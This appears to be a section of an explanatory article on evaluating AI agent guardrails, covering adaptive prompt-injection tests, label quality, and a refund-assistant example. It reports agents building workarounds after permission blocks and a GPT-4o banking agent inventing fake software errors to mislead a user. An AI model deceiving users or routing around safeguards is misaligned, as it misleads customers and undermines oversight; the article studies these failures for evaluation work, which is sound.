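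Anthropic argues that auto mode's two layers, the injection detector and the action classifier, "compound". The design gives some reason to expect this, because the classifier never sees the tool results that could have misled the agent, but the article reports no combined miss rate. The shop could apply the same principle by giving its checks different evidence. A customer's false claim of damage may mislead both a model and a clerk who read it, but the courier's delivery record doesn't depend on what the customer wrote.

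### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Most attack results in this field come from fixed tests, in which the attacks don't change in response to the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and tries to get around it. A fixed test can show whether a guardrail stops familiar attacks, but it can greatly overstate how well the guardrail resists a determined attacker.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences that work on or inside the model.

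Adaptive tests of rule-based monitors are rare. *guardscope* counts only one published example, by Narisetty and colleagues, who tested Progent three times on part of AgentDojo with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent. However, they note that Progent's developers had also run their own adaptive tests.

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
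| Successful attacks, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Successful attacks, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Successful attacks, office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average task success under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the attacks in this test, but this is weak evidence that it would resist a skilled attacker. The test used one small model, 24 user tasks and one type of adaptive attack. That attack did worse than the standard one on average, possibly because the agent was less likely to follow it. No attack on the office tasks succeeded even without Progent, so those tasks can't show whether it stops attacks, and including them lowers every average attack success rate by a third. The researchers also work for a company that builds security tools of this kind.

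A language model wrote and updated Progent's rules, so the test doesn't directly measure how well fixed rules withstand attacks. An attacker can get past fixed rules only by finding a harmful action the rules permit or a route they don't cover.

The success rate for a single attack also greatly understates what a persistent attacker can achieve. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in adaptive tests of coding agents. Attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred, so some cases were probably much harder to attack than others.

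### Who runs the tests and labels the cases

Most of the figures come from the guardrails' own developers, who also choose the test tasks and configure the competing systems. A developer's score can be much higher than a competitor's measurement of the same system, as with AgentDoG 1.5 on R-Judge. Outside tests help, but Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs test and published the results itself. Willison asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

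Ji and colleagues tested auto mode independently, and their results show how much a rate depends on which actions it counts. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, reproduces the overall counts. The second row below is calculated from the published rates.

| Actions counted | Unauthorised actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
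| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |

The same 22 mistakes give a false-block rate of 20% as a measure of what a user would experience, or 32% as a measure of the classifier.

In this test, Claude Opus labelled which actions were unauthorised and people checked its labels, so a model from the same family as the product helped to grade it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* also used Claude models to assess reviews by Claude models, and warns that such evaluators can favour outputs like their own.

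Errors in model-made labels can be large. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines how many of the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction files could be enforced by the product's built-in controls. A classifier put the share at 16.6%. In a sample that two people labelled independently, only about 35% of the rules it had marked as enforceable actually were. It often marked a rule as enforceable when a control could block a command or file named in the rule but could not express the rule's full condition. For example, a control can block access to a particular file, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", which depends on what a file contains.

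### Do the test tasks resemble real use?

The mix of easy and hard cases can change a miss rate as much as the guardrail does. Suppose a judge misses 5% of clearly improper refunds and 70% of ambiguous ones. Its overall miss rate is 11.5% if one case in ten is ambiguous, and 37.5% if half are. This helps explain the gap between Anthropic's 17% and the 81% that Ji and colleagues found. To predict its own miss rate, the shop would need to know how often its customers' claims are ambiguous.

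Test environments also tend to be more permissive than real workplaces. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, first without restrictions and then under strict limits on network access, file changes and administrator rights. The limits reduced every agent's success rate, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and raised the average cost per task by 16% to 167%.

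Part of that loss came from the test itself. The strict limits made seven tasks impossible, and without them the loss ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points. Some automatic graders also rejected correct work. On one task, the original grader failed all 36 runs because the agents had not installed a tool in the expected folder, which the limits had made read-only. When the researchers changed the grader to accept the tool in a permitted folder, 81% of the runs passed.

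### What agents do after a block

A guardrail's log records a blocked action as a success, but the agent usually keeps working. In the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, the operating system enforced the limits and the agents received only ordinary error messages, without the kind of explanation that LeanGuard gives. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, the runs ended as follows:

| | No restrictions | Strict limits |
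|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The agents rarely gave up. In runs that met a network block, they were refused network access 10.5 times on average. In a closer study of two tasks, one agent's typical cost roughly tripled, almost entirely because it built workarounds, such as compiling tools it couldn't download. Such workarounds can be legitimate, but an agent that keeps trying may also find an unsafe route that no rule covers.

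An agent may also mislead the user about why it can't help. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026), a paper from J.P. Morgan, describes a GPT-4o banking agent that refused to release payment information until the user verified their identity. When the user threatened to end the agent's connection, it replied with what looked like software errors. It returned to normal when the user offered the verification code.

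The researchers report that the errors were invented. This is hard to confirm without a controlled test, because the messages closely resemble those of a common Python library for retrying failed requests. However, the memory addresses in the messages contain a letter that cannot appear in a real address, which supports the researchers' claim.

Rodríguez and colleagues then ran controlled experiments with GPT-4o in simulated bank departments. Fixed rules blocked what the customer wanted, while a second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. Over nine levels, numbered 0 to 8, they increased the pressure on the agent and took away its honest ways out, such as admitting that it was an AI or citing a policy. These are the results for the main banking scenario:

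| Level | Turns with a fabricated obstacle |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0 of 420 |
| 5, four long sessions | 14 of 240 |
| 7, four long sessions | 71 of 240 |

Fabrication occurred in six of the eight long (60-turn) sessions, and four of those six had more than five fabricated turns. With just eight sessions, the 95% interval for the share with fabrication is about 41% to 93%, and it applies only to these conditions. In a separate session at level 5, the agent blamed a delayed "hand-off" between two systems, although its instructions mentioned only a loading screen.

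The conditions were extreme. From level 2 the instructions permitted "plausible explanations", from level 3 they hinted at fabrication, and at level 7 they included examples of it. The finding of zero fabrications at the lower levels also depends on how the study defined fabrication, because at level 4 the agent cited audit restrictions that its instructions never mentioned, and the researchers did not count this as fabrication. The study used one model from 2024, and no controlled session reproduced the apparent crash.

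Giving the agent correct account data didn't always stop the fabrication. The agent used the data when it arrived before any fabrication, and ignored it in all four trials where it had already fabricated at least two turns. Each condition had only one trial, so the pattern needs replication.

The experiments do show that an agent can obey every rule on its actions and still deceive the user. Suppose a guardrail blocks an improper refund and the shop's assistant tells the customer that the payment system is down. The customer may then wait for a repair instead of asking a clerk to review the decision. The shop could reduce this risk by letting the assistant say that it can't approve the refund and refer the customer to a clerk. The results partly support this, since the agent fabricated no obstacles at levels 0 to 3, where it could still refer customers to another department.

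### What a sound evaluation would report

No single rate covers all of these problems. For the refund assistant, a sound evaluation would report at least the following:

| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Misses | The number and source of the unsafe cases, who labelled them, the interval, and separate results for fixed and adaptive attacks |
| False blocks | The rate per call and the share of complete runs with at least one |
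| Task success | Results with and without the guardrail, counting separately the tasks that the rules forbid |
| Delay | Typical and slowest times, and the cost of extra model calls |
| Coverage | Which routes to the payment system the guardrail checks, confirmed by attempting forbidden actions |
| Behaviour after a block | Whether the agent stopped, asked for help, found a permitted alternative or tried another unsafe route, and what it told the customer |

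If the shop uses several checks, it should also test them together, since their separate miss rates don't determine the combined one.

To show with 95% confidence that a guardrail misses less than 1% of improper refunds, the shop would need to test it on about 300 varied improper refunds and find no misses. It could collect these examples by having a clerk review a random sample of the refunds the guardrail allowed, since reviewing only blocked refunds would reveal false blocks but no misses.
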